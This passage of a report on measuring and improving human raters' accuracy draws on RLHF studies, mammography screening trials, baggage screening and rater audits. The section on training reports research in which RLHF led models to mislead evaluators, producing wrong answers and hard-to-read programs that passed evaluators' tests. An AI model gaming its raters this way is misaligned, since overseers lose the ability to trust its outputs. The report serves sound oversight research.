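Differences in difficulty between items can produce a shortfall like this. Suppose raters are right 85% of the time on four-fifths of the items and 35% of the time on the rest, which averages 75%. A majority vote of five raters raises accuracy to 97% on the easier items but lowers it to 24% on the hard ones, so overall accuracy is 83%. With hundreds of raters, overall accuracy would fall to 80%, because the majority would be wrong on every hard item.

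A short time limit can make an item hard for every rater. If an answer wrongly says that Britain bought its Suez Canal shares before the canal opened, and finding the mistake takes ten minutes, five raters with three minutes each will probably all miss it. Extra ratings help most with lapses of attention and differences in knowledge, which vary from person to person.

### When training makes errors harder to find

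The curve can also change when developers update the model whose outputs people rate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed this with two small models of that period. For each task, people judged the answers a model gave to 250 questions before and after RLHF.

Thirty-five freelancers answering questions about long passages had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right, after reading a model's argument for one of them. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words), which would take roughly 15 minutes to read in full. Ten students working on programming problems had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

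| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong judgments, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, chatbot users' general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After RLHF, people approved the models' outputs more often, although the outputs were hardly more correct. In the first row, people did worse than a coin flip after RLHF. They were trying just as hard as before. They used the full three minutes on passages both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it (558 seconds, up from 540).

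In the programming case, evaluators in a pilot wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the dataset. After this training, the model's incorrect programs often passed every test evaluators wrote. These programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so evaluators depended more on their tests.

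The study shows that a time limit that works for one version of a model may be too short for the next, even if the outputs look much the same. It doesn't show that longer reviews would have solved the problem, because the time limits never varied. The training rewards didn't come from these timed judgments, and the ratings behind the first row came from people with no time limit.

### Time to disagree with the AI

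If raters stop thinking once they have a plausible answer from the AI, more time might help them reject a bad one. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 47 crowd workers who predicted whether students would pass a class. After 15 practice cases, participants saw an AI's prediction on each of 36 cases and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds to decide. They couldn't move on before the time was up.

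The researchers reversed eight correct AI predictions to see whether people would notice. Participants rejected 48% of these when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25 seconds. The trend was statistically significant, but the data were also compatible with almost no effect. On the other 28 cases, participants disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time at every time limit, although the AI was wrong on a quarter of them. More time seems to have helped only where people knew enough to spot the mistake.

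A second experiment, with 479 people, tested whether to give more time to cases where the AI was less confident. People saw three facts about each student that the AI lacked, so they had a chance to correct it. The mean time was 17.5 seconds in every group with AI advice.

| | All cases | Low-confidence cases the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI advice, 25 seconds each | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI advice, 17.5 seconds each | 61.5% | 36.4% |
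| AI advice, 10 or 25 seconds at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI advice, 25 seconds if its confidence was low, otherwise 10 | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Moving time to the AI's low-confidence cases did not raise overall accuracy. On the AI's low-confidence errors, people who had 25 seconds and saw its wrong prediction were right 37.5% of the time, compared with 61.8% for people who had the same time but saw no prediction. The extra time therefore did not make up for the effect of seeing a wrong prediction. Telling people that the AI's confidence was low helped significantly on these errors, but every group that saw the confidence also had adjusted times, so the confidence label alone may explain the improvement.

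In a study by Rastogi and colleagues, people who had only 10 seconds to consider the AI's confident predictions followed them 84% of the time, compared with 88% for people who had 17.5 seconds for every case. The researchers had expected the opposite. They suspect that people came to distrust the AI in general because they spent most of their time on its weakest predictions.

Time pressure can have the opposite effect. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), crowd workers solved logic puzzles in which they chose medicines for sick aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Participants under time pressure saw a 60-second countdown for each puzzle. It turned red at zero, but they could keep working.

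In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the timers. Those without AI help took 41 seconds per puzzle when timed and 63 when untimed, and scored about the same (0.59 and 0.58 out of 1). Some of the time people take without a deadline may therefore not improve their scores. But after working with the timers, people tended to keep up the pace without them, which makes the comparison less clear.

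The second experiment avoided this by giving each of its 316 participants either timers throughout or none. Everyone worked faster with the timers. Among people who saw the AI's recommendation before answering, those with timers were also significantly more likely to follow it when it was wrong or second-best. Whether someone over-relied on the AI in the first ten minutes predicted whether they would do so in the next ten, so a team could give a longer minimum time only to the raters who need it.

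Neither task involved rating AI outputs, and nobody seems to have varied the time limit in the same way for raters who read long answers with an assistant's critique. The time people spent on a ten-line profile, measured in seconds, is a weak guide to how many minutes a rater needs for a research report.

### What raters do with their minutes

Raters may use much less time than a team allows. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers judged AI-written legal work on 30 tasks. The researchers encouraged them to spend no more than 20 minutes on each evaluation. The median was 4.7 minutes when lawyers scored one document against a list of criteria and 1.9 minutes when they chose the better of two.

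Direct comparison, the faster method, also seemed to work better. The researchers had instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write documents at three levels of quality. Direct comparisons ranked the document with the higher intended quality above the other 66.9% of the time, and scores did so 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Spending more time on an item doesn't guarantee a better judgment if the form directs the rater's attention to the wrong things.

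Part of the advantage may come from a shortcut, since the better documents were usually longer and a rater can see length in two seconds. Yang and colleagues had lawyers judge 300 more pairs in which the weaker document was the longer one. They estimate that length was associated with about 66% of the original above-chance preference for better documents. If that share held for all the comparisons, lawyers would have picked the better document only about 56% of the time without the length cue. However, length could be part of quality in legal work, where thoroughness matters.

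A minimum time per item can stop raters from clicking through very quickly. In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) asked crowd workers how strongly chatbot answers supported various claims. The form made raters wait for a quarter of the estimated reading time before they could continue. The median item had 340 words, or about 82 seconds of reading at 250 words a minute, so the minimum wait was only about 20 seconds.

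In a study by Botas and colleagues, the median rater spent 49 seconds. Raters finished 71% of the 1,883 ratings in less than the estimated reading time, and only 45% of the ratings came from people who had passed both attention checks. The main analysis used the 673 ratings left after filtering. A timer set to the full estimated reading time would have prevented the quickest answers, but raters could still have looked at another window instead of reading.

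### More output than people can check

The time available for each item can also shrink without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose one rater works eight hours a day and an AI produces 120 answers a day. She can give each answer four minutes, which makes her 72% accurate on the invented curve. An assistant that doubles her speed raises this to 82%. If the AI's output then doubles to 240 answers, she has only two minutes for each, and her accuracy falls back to 72% even with the assistant.

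She could instead spend ten minutes on each of 48 answers and be 85% accurate on those, leaving the others unchecked. If the team wants to know how often the model is wrong, a random sample of 48 careful labels may be more useful than 120 hurried ones. Rating more answers reduces sampling error, but it doesn't remove an error that every hurried rating shares. If the team needs to catch flawed answers before users see them, it should use routing to choose which answers get the ten minutes, because a random sample would miss most of the flawed ones.

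### Choosing a budget

A fixed limit suits items of similar length and difficulty. Otherwise it gives short answers more time than they need and long ones too little. A 250-word answer takes about a minute to read and a 2,000-word answer about eight, so a five-minute limit leaves about four minutes to check the first and isn't enough to read the second. A team can instead set each item's limit to its reading time, including the critique, plus an allowance for checking.

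Time limits also make raters more likely to miss flaws. A rater who runs out of time before she reaches the fifth paragraph of the Suez answer will probably mark it "accurate," and her label will look the same in the data as one based on a full check. An option such as "not enough time" would keep unfinished reviews separate, and the team could send those items to someone with a longer limit.

Difficulty-based budgets give more time to items that are likely to need it. If a share *r* of items is difficult and the others get a minimum time *m*, an average budget of *b* minutes leaves

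time per difficult item = (*b* − (1 − *r*) × *m*) / *r*

If the average is five minutes per item, the minimum is two, and 15% of items are marked as difficult, the policy that Rastogi and colleagues derived gives each difficult item 22 minutes and every other item two. This policy is optimal only if more time helps on difficult items and doesn't help on the rest, and their second experiment shows that a team shouldn't assume this. The AI's confidence is also an imperfect sign of difficulty, so the minimum has to be long enough for a rater to notice when the AI is confidently wrong.

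A pilot can measure how accuracy changes with time per item. The team would give the same items to different raters under randomly assigned limits of, say, 3, 6 and 12 minutes, both with and without the assistant, and record how long they took. The limits have to be random because people often spend longer on harder items, which can make extra time look useless or even harmful. The team should report results separately for items the assistant got right and items it got wrong, since a short limit may reduce accuracy only a little when the assistant is right but a great deal when it is wrong.

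## What does computer-aided mammography show?

Most of the experiments described so far used small sets of items whose correct labels the researchers already knew. In breast screening, researchers have tested computer assistants on hundreds of thousands of real cases and then waited to see which cancers the radiologists had missed. Like many people who rate AI outputs, these radiologists search for rare flaws in a long series of mostly sound items.

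### Five cancers in a thousand women

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast, and a standard screening examination has two views of each breast. A radiologist decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Without AI, radiologists in southwest Sweden find about 5 cancers per 1,000 women screened, so someone who reads 5,000 examinations a year sees about 25.

European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram and can refer difficult cases to a consensus meeting. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one more for about every 2,300 extra readings. Many countries are short of breast radiologists to do the extra readings.

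Two readers still miss some cancers. An interval cancer is one that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last one. These cancers generally have a worse prognosis than those found at screening, so their number is an important measure of how well a program works. But most aren't reading mistakes. For *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms in 119 Swiss cases. They judged that the original readers might have missed something in 37 (31%), and saw no sign of cancer in the other 82, even in hindsight.

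### Why early computer-aided detection disappointed

Computer-aided detection (CAD) arrived in the early 2000s. The software marked suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to look at again.

*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD) of interval cancers at prior negative screening mammograms* (2003) reports an experiment in which 19 radiologists read 120 old mammograms, 31 of them from women who later turned out to have interval cancers. With CAD, the radiologists identified the cancer in 42.1% of readings, up from 32.2% without it. The main problem with CAD was that they also wrongly recalled 23.9% of the cancer-free cases, up from 16.9%. The software had marked something on 73 of the 89 mammograms without cancer.

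A quarter of the cases in that experiment had cancer, a much higher share than in a clinic, where the same software would cause many more false alarms for each extra cancer found. If 5 of 1,000 women had cancer, the same changes in detection and recall rates would mean that radiologists found half an extra cancer on average and recalled about 70 more healthy women, or roughly 140 needless recalls per extra cancer. The real ratio could be better or worse, because the cancers in the experiment were unusually hard to see and the radiologists recalled far more people than they would in practice.

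CAD didn't help radiologists find more cancers in clinics either. Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared screening with and without CAD among 323,973 women between 2003 and 2009. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without it, according to a summary in *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms through training test set with immediate feedback*. They correctly cleared 91.6% of healthy women with CAD and 91.4% without it.

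Fenton and colleagues found that after clinics introduced CAD, radiologists detected more in situ cancers, which haven't spread into the surrounding tissue and may never do so. The rate rose from 1.17 to 1.57 per 1,000 mammograms, though this could be due to chance. There was no matching increase in detected invasive cancers. Lång and colleagues cite this result, add that CAD increased false alarms and their costs, and conclude that its use in screening could not be justified.

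### Letting the AI decide how many people look

Deep-learning systems, trained on large collections of labeled images to recognize cancer, renewed interest in computer-aided mammography. The main randomized test is MASAI, a trial of 105,934 women at four Swedish screening sites. Half had standard double reading. In the other half, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

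The radiologists in the AI group saw the score from the start. For roughly the riskiest 30% of examinations, the program also highlighted suspicious spots, but the radiologists were supposed to turn these marks on only after a first reading. The workflow was AI-first for the score and independent-first for the location. Lång and colleagues showed the score because they wanted to exploit the bias it would introduce. A low score should make radiologists less likely to recall healthy women, and a high score should make them less likely to overlook cancers.

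*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found and the work required. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the interval cancers.

| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
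| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists found 29% more cancers in the AI group (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Fewer readings were enough because the score separated examinations likely to show cancer from those unlikely to. Among the first 40,000 or so women in the AI group, radiologists found 208 cancers in the 2,875 examinations that scored 10 (one in 14) and six in the 30,464 that scored 7 or below (about one in 5,000).

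The radiologists used their own judgment as well as the program's scores. They were told to recall the women with the highest 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Hernström and colleagues report that they recalled only 38.9% of these women.

The evidence on interval cancers is less conclusive. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial had set a 20% increase as its limit in advance, so it shows that the AI workflow was acceptably safe by that standard, but not that it prevents interval cancers.

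The rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers but was followed by only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Chance could also explain part of the gap. Reassuringly, 53 of the 76 were invasive, and the number of low-grade in situ cancers didn't rise.

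This also affects how to read the last row of the table. The share of cancers found at screening is

cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

Finding a harmless cancer raises the share of cancers detected at screening as much as finding a dangerous one does. The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% is statistically significant, but about two-thirds of it would have occurred even if the number of interval cancers hadn't changed.

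### The AI as an independent reader

An AI can also judge mammograms separately, as another radiologist would. In ScreenTrustCAD, Dembrower and colleagues' Swedish study of 55,581 women, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Any of the three could send a case to the consensus meeting, where the radiologists did see the AI's result. Because all three judged the same mammograms, the researchers could compare different pairings. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports that one radiologist and the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and led to 4% fewer recalls.

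Adding AI to the two radiologists finds more cancers, but it also leads to more consensus discussions and recalls. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), the AI program Transpara independently checked the mammograms of 15,356 German women, and every examination it scored 10 went to the consensus meeting. The two radiologists flagged 105 cancers and the AI added 10, an increase of 9.5%. Cases sent to the meeting rose from 1,403 to 2,264, and recalls rose from 689 to 838, which is about 86 more discussions and 15 more recalls for each extra cancer.

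All nine of the invasive cancers that only the AI flagged belonged to a subtype with a relatively good prognosis. The AI missed 13 cancers that radiologists caught, including four that were triple-negative, an aggressive subtype. The study counted only cancers that a radiologist or the AI had flagged, so it can't show how many cancers both missed.

### An assistant that speaks up only when it disagrees

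PRAIM, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, covered 463,094 women and 119 radiologists, who chose for each examination whether to use the AI. The software, Vara MG, tagged more than half of all examinations as normal before anyone read them. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these to be unsuspicious, an alert showed her the suspicious region and prompted her to reconsider.

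Radiologists saw this alert in 2,233 examinations and changed their verdict in 1,077 of them, or 48%. In 204 of those, the woman had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues say radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, although the second reader might have caught some. By comparison, the veterinary radiologists who judged first revised only about 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI's flags. People may be more willing to reconsider when alerts are rare and often right, and when they have to respond to each one.

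The overall result needs more caution because radiologists didn't choose at random which examinations to read with the AI software. They could see the "normal" tags in their case list before choosing. Some read the tagged examinations with AI and switched to their usual program for the rest, so the comparison group started out with more cancers. The raw detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without.

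To correct for this, the researchers adjusted for the AI's tag and for which radiologists had read each examination, and gave the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group. The adjusted rates were 6.7 and 5.7, a gain of 17.6%, so about half of the estimated gain comes from the correction. The gain held up in several checks, but the evidence is weaker than a randomized trial would give, and some of the researchers work for the company that makes the software.

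| Study | What the AI did | When radiologists saw its opinion | Cancers found, compared with double reading | Recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernström and colleagues (MASAI) | Set the number of readers and marked suspicious spots | Score first, marks after a first reading | +29% | +8%, could be chance |
| Dembrower and colleagues (ScreenTrustCAD) | Replaced one of two readers | At the consensus meeting | +4% | −4% |
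| Eisemann and colleagues (PRAIM) | Tagged normal cases and questioned some verdicts | Tag first, alert after a verdict | +18% | −2.5%, could be chance |
| Lehnen and colleagues | Acted as a third reader | At the consensus meeting | +9.5% | +22% |

### When the AI is wrong

Screening trials report averages, which can hide harm on the cases the AI gets wrong. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), radiologists read mammograms much less accurately when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Sánchez (2026) describes the same pattern in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Sánchez points out that the evidence of harm comes from smaller or non-randomized studies, whereas the evidence of benefit in breast screening comes from a large trial.

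A wrong "normal" result from the AI may be more dangerous than a false alarm, because nothing prompts the radiologist to look again. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example in which the AI finds nothing on a mammogram, and the radiologist, on a busy day, quickly signs it off and misses a small tumor.

The PRAIM data contain a hint that tagging examinations as normal makes radiologists less careful. Radiologists using the AI software found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations it had tagged as normal, or 0.13 per 1,000. Radiologists working without it found 25 among 107,164 that the AI had also classed as normal, or 0.23 per 1,000. Those using the software also read tagged examinations faster (a median of 16 seconds, against 30 for unclassified ones). But the cancer counts are small, the rates are unadjusted,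 and different radiologists read the two sets.

Even if the whole difference were real, it would mean about 16 missed cancers, far fewer than the 204 found after alerts. A screening program might reasonably accept that tradeoff. It could also miss fewer cancers by hiding the "normal" tag and keeping the alert, but PRAIM didn't test that combination.

### Better models, better workflows or easier comparisons?

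The models have improved. The CAD software in the 2003 experiment marked 82% of the cancer-free mammograms, while PRAIM's safety net was triggered by 1.5% of all examinations. In Lehnen's study, the AI alone flagged 102 of the 115 cancers, compared with about 88 for an average radiologist.

But a newer model can improve on cancers that people already find without catching more of the ones they miss, where help matters most. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared two versions of one commercial model on Norwegian examinations. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the figures were nearly the same, at 44.5% and 45.0%.

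Workflow seems to matter at least as much. Lehnen and colleagues used a version of Transpara that, according to its manufacturer, has the same algorithm as the one in MASAI. Using AI in MASAI led to 76 more detected cancers and only seven more false alarms, while adding it as a third reader in Lehnen's study led to 10 more detected cancers and 139 more false alarms. MASAI's radiologists could take the AI's score into account as they read, and most examinations had only one reader who might raise a false alarm. The contrast isn't due to workflow alone, though, because the two screening programs also differed in other ways. Double reading led to recalls for 4.5% of women in the German program and 1.9% in the Swedish one.

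Practice may have helped as well. The detection gain in MASAI rose from 20% in the interim analysis to 29% at the end, though this change is small enough to be due to chance. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to work with the AI and trusted it more after seeing the test results of women they had recalled.

The studies also made different comparisons. Early CAD studies compared radiologists with and without the software. MASAI tested whether one radiologist with AI could match two without it on most examinations. This is a harder test for the AI, so an easier comparison can't explain MASAI's better result. But the trial had no group with single reading and no AI, or with AI and two radiologists for every examination, so it can't separate the effect of adding AI from the effect of removing the second reader.

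The measured gain in cancer detection varies with study design. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) combined three randomized or paired trials and found 13% more cancers with AI, with an interval from 17% fewer to 55% more. Five non-randomized studies showed a gain of 22%, with a much narrower interval of 8% to 37%. The researchers warn that larger gains would be expected in non-randomized studies if the groups differed from the start.

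### What carries over to AI outputs

In any kind of rating, most flags can be false alarms when flaws are rare. Suppose 5 of every 1,000 logs from an AI agent show sabotage. An assistant that catches all five but flags 10% of the logs without sabotage will give raters about 100 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in 20 will be right. Raters who check those flags for a week may stop taking them seriously. When flaws are this rare, reducing false alarms can matter more than catching the last few flaws.

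Screening programs handle false alarms by treating a flag as a referral for further checks. A suspicious mammogram leads to a consensus meeting, then to more images and perhaps a biopsy, and only the biopsy settles the diagnosis. In rating work, however, the first person's flag is often the final label. A team looking for rare flaws could add a second stage of review, so that raters can flag possible flaws freely without filling the data with mistaken labels.

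MASAI also used a cautious form of routing, in which the AI's score determined whether one person or two read each mammogram. A rating team could do the same and still have a human look at every item. This wouldn't reduce the work as much as letting the AI label the cases it is confident about, but it gives people a chance to catch the AI's confident mistakes.

The order of events in PRAIM suits rating work too. The rater would first judge the Suez answer on her own, and the assistant would interrupt only if she marked it "accurate" and the assistant was confident that it contained an error. She would read far fewer critiques. The team would need to choose the assistant's confidence threshold for its own items, since an assistant that interrupts on every tenth answer would bring back the problem of early CAD.

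Screening also differs from rating AI outputs in that tumors don't adapt to the people who look for them, while language models trained on human ratings can adapt to their raters, as Wen and colleagues showed. If developers train a model on labels from assisted raters, it could learn to produce the flaws that both the raters and the assistant overlook. A screening AI that worked last year will probably still work on this year's mammograms from the same machine, but a critic tested on one chatbot may do worse on its successor.

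Cancer screening programs also tend to learn whether a reading was correct. A biopsy settles most suspicious cases within weeks or months, and a cancer registry reveals many of the missed cancers within a few years. Nobody keeps a similar registry of false claims that raters approved, so if a rater accepts the sentence about British money and the Suez Canal, the team may never find out.

Even with a registry, rare misses are hard to measure. MASAI followed more than 100,000 women for at least two years and recorded about 175 interval cancers, too few to establish whether a 12% reduction was real. A team that wants to know whether an assistant reduces misses that occur in one or two of every 1,000 outputs would need to check a similar number of outputs carefully, or plant flaws itself.

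## How can a team check its raters' accuracy?

A labeling team has to collect its own evidence of how often its raters are right, because it has nothing like a cancer registry to reveal the flaws they miss.

| Check | What the team does | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden gold items | Mixes in items whose correct labels it already knows | Careless or poorly trained raters | Over-reliance, if the assistant is right on those items |
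| Seeded errors | Plants a known flaw in an item, or a mistake in the assistant's opinion | Whether raters catch that type of mistake | Mistakes nobody thought to plant |
| Blind expert re-review | Has an expert relabel a random sample without seeing the first label or the assistant's opinion | Mistakes nobody expected | Rare mistakes, unless the sample is large |
| Agreement between raters | Gives the same item to several people | Unclear instructions and random clicking | Mistakes that raters share |
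| Behavioral logs | Records times, clicks, searches and edits | Labels entered too fast for anyone to have read the item | Whether the rater understood what she read |

Teams often use gold items as a qualification test before the real work starts. In *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery*, Ahmadzadeh, Adhyapak and colleagues (2025) describe a project in which people had to pass such a test even to draw boxes around objects in photos, and a second person checked every box. They also warn that teams that go over budget tend to sacrifice quality before quantity, because missing labels are easier to notice than bad ones.

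Short tests often give the wrong result. If a rater must get at least 14 of 20 gold items right to pass, someone whose true accuracy is 75% will fail about one time in five, and someone whose true accuracy is only 60% will pass one time in four. A team should therefore combine results over several weeks before it dismisses anyone.

Blind re-review also requires a large sample when flaws are rare. If an expert rechecks 300 answers that raters marked "accurate" and finds no missed flaws, up to 1% of such labels could still be wrong.

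### Accuracy where the assistant is wrong

An audit should mainly measure the raters' accuracy on items the assistant gets wrong. If the assistant is right on 88% of items, a rater who copies every answer meets an 85% accuracy target without reading anything. The team needs the other 12% to distinguish her from a rater who checks the answers.

To estimate accuracy to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, a team needs about

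*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *m*²

items, where *p* is the accuracy it expects to find. For an accuracy of 70% and a margin of 5 points, that is 3.84 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.0025, or 323 items. All 323 have to be items the assistant got wrong. If it errs on 12% of items, a random audit needs 323 / 0.12, or about 2,700 items with gold labels, to find enough of its errors.

| Margin of error | Assistant errors needed | Size of a random audit |
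|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 81 | 675 |
| ±5 points | 323 | 2,692 |
| ±3 points | 897 | 7,475 |

At ten minutes each, the gold labels in the middle row take about 450 hours of expert time, and nearly 400 of those hours are spent on items the assistant got right. The formula also assumes one label per item and applies to the team as a whole. With 30 assistant errors per person, the margin of error for an individual rater is about 16 points.

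A team can find errors faster by oversampling items the assistant is likely to get wrong. With the DeepMind fact-checker, about 820 low-confidence sentences would contain 323 errors. But raters may be worse at catching errors the assistant makes confidently, so the audit should sample both low-confidence and other items and weight each group's result by its share of the assistant's errors. In that study, the weights would be 47% for low-confidence sentences and 53% for the rest.

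Seeding is faster still. The team gives the rater an item with a known label and a wrong opinion from the assistant, so 323 seeded items provide 323 assistant errors. The team should plant both false critiques of sound passages and flaws that the assistant fails to mention, because a rater may be good at rejecting bad complaints but poor at noticing what the assistant missed. The most realistic seeds are probably mistakes the assistant has made on earlier items.

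### Fake weapons in real luggage

Many countries require airports to test their baggage screeners with fake threats. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the scan of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, she immediately learns that it was a test. The system records the share of fake threats she catches. Under EU rules, a screener whose share falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before screening again.

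At one European airport, screeners caught 88% of the fake threats inserted into X-ray images. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate how realistic 600 of these images were. About 34% looked unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, and others were in places where no attacker would hide them, such as on top of a small purse. Images of loose items in a tray looked unrealistic 65% of the time, compared with 8% for images of a bag.

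Unrealistic threats are probably easier to spot, so the 88% likely overstates how many real weapons screeners would catch. The scores still seem useful for comparing people, since screeners who do well on them also do better on a certification test. The same applies to a labeling team's results. Raters who catch 80% of planted errors may not catch 80% of real ones, but the team can still use the catch rates to compare two displays if both get the same planted errors. If every planted error is a wrong date, raters may learn to check only dates.

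### People miss more when flaws are rare

People also miss a larger share of flawed items when such items are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. The same effect appears in searches of mammograms and baggage scans.

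People miss rare targets partly because they stop looking sooner. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, they look at fewer objects and answer "absent" faster when targets are rare. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that many misses were hasty responses that people corrected when they had the chance. An undo button is therefore worth having, but it didn't solve the problem in later experiments with harder searches. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and attributed the misses mainly to drifting attention.

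Adding more targets helps people catch rare ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies Wolfe and colleagues tried, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback made people catch more rare targets, though the bursts also caused more false alarms. Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that newly trained airport screeners also did better when threats were frequent, and that the improvement lasted after threats became rare again.

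Seeded errors can improve raters' work as well as measure it, but perhaps only for the types of error the team plants. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a T or an O among similar letters. Each target appeared in 10% of 150 ordinary trials, which were mixed with 50 extra trials that always contained a target. When all the extra targets were Ts, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials but no more of the Os. The reverse held when the extra targets were Os.

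In another of their experiments, 80% of the extra targets were of one type. Students' detection of that type in ordinary trials rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while detection of the other type rose only from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be due to chance. Eye tracking in a similar experiment suggested that this happened because the extra trials drew people's attention to shapes that resembled the common target, without making them inspect more of the display.

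Letters are much simpler than chatbot answers, and Becker and colleagues think that varied examples from a broad category, such as weapons, might help people find other items in that category. Until someone tests this idea on text, a team should plant every type of flaw it wants raters to catch.

Seeding can also make raters more willing to report flaws without making them better at recognizing them. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) tested two arrangements in which volunteers searched for tumor-like spots that were present in 4% of images. One arrangement used two readers per image. The other used one reader and used the saved effort for extra images that always had a target, which raised the share of images with targets to 44%. With more realistic spots, the second arrangement led to more hits and more false alarms, but did not convincingly improve volunteers'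 ability to distinguish targets from harmless spots. Only 14 people served as first readers, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Still, an audit has to include items without flaws, because otherwise raters who flag everything will appear highly accurate.

A team may need many seeds. If 10 of 1,000 answers contain a flaw, the team would have to add 100 flawed answers to raise that share to 10%. If it later stops seeding, it shouldn't expect raters to keep catching flaws at the rate it measured.

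### When agreement means copying

Gold labels are expensive, so many teams judge raters by how often they agree with one another. Dawid–Skene, a method from 1979, estimates each rater's accuracy from that agreement. It describes each rater with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater gives each label to items of each true type. For example, a rater might correctly label 95% of the accurate answers but only 60% of the inaccurate ones.

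The method starts with rough guesses, such as the majority's labels, and then repeats two steps until the results stop changing:

1. It uses the current matrices to calculate how probable each possible true label is for every item.
2. It uses those probabilities to recalculate every rater's matrix.

Suppose accurate and inaccurate answers are equally common, and the method currently estimates that Ana is right 90% of the time and Ben and Carla are each right 60% of the time. Ana calls the Suez answer inaccurate, while the other two call it accurate. The probability of those three labels is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the answer is inaccurate, and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if it is accurate. The first number is four times the second, so the method puts the chance that the answer is inaccurate at 80%, even though the majority disagrees. In the next step, the item counts as 0.8 of a correct label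 for Ana and 0.2 of an incorrect one.

Multiplying the three probabilities is valid only if raters' mistakes are independent given the true label. A shared assistant breaks that assumption. Suppose five people label the same items as accurate or inaccurate, with access to an assistant that is right 88% of the time. Three copy it, while the other two ignore it and are right 90% of the time.

| | True accuracy | Accuracy inferred from agreement |
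|---|---|---|
| Three raters who copy the assistant | 88% | 100% |
| Two raters who check for themselves | 90% | 80% |

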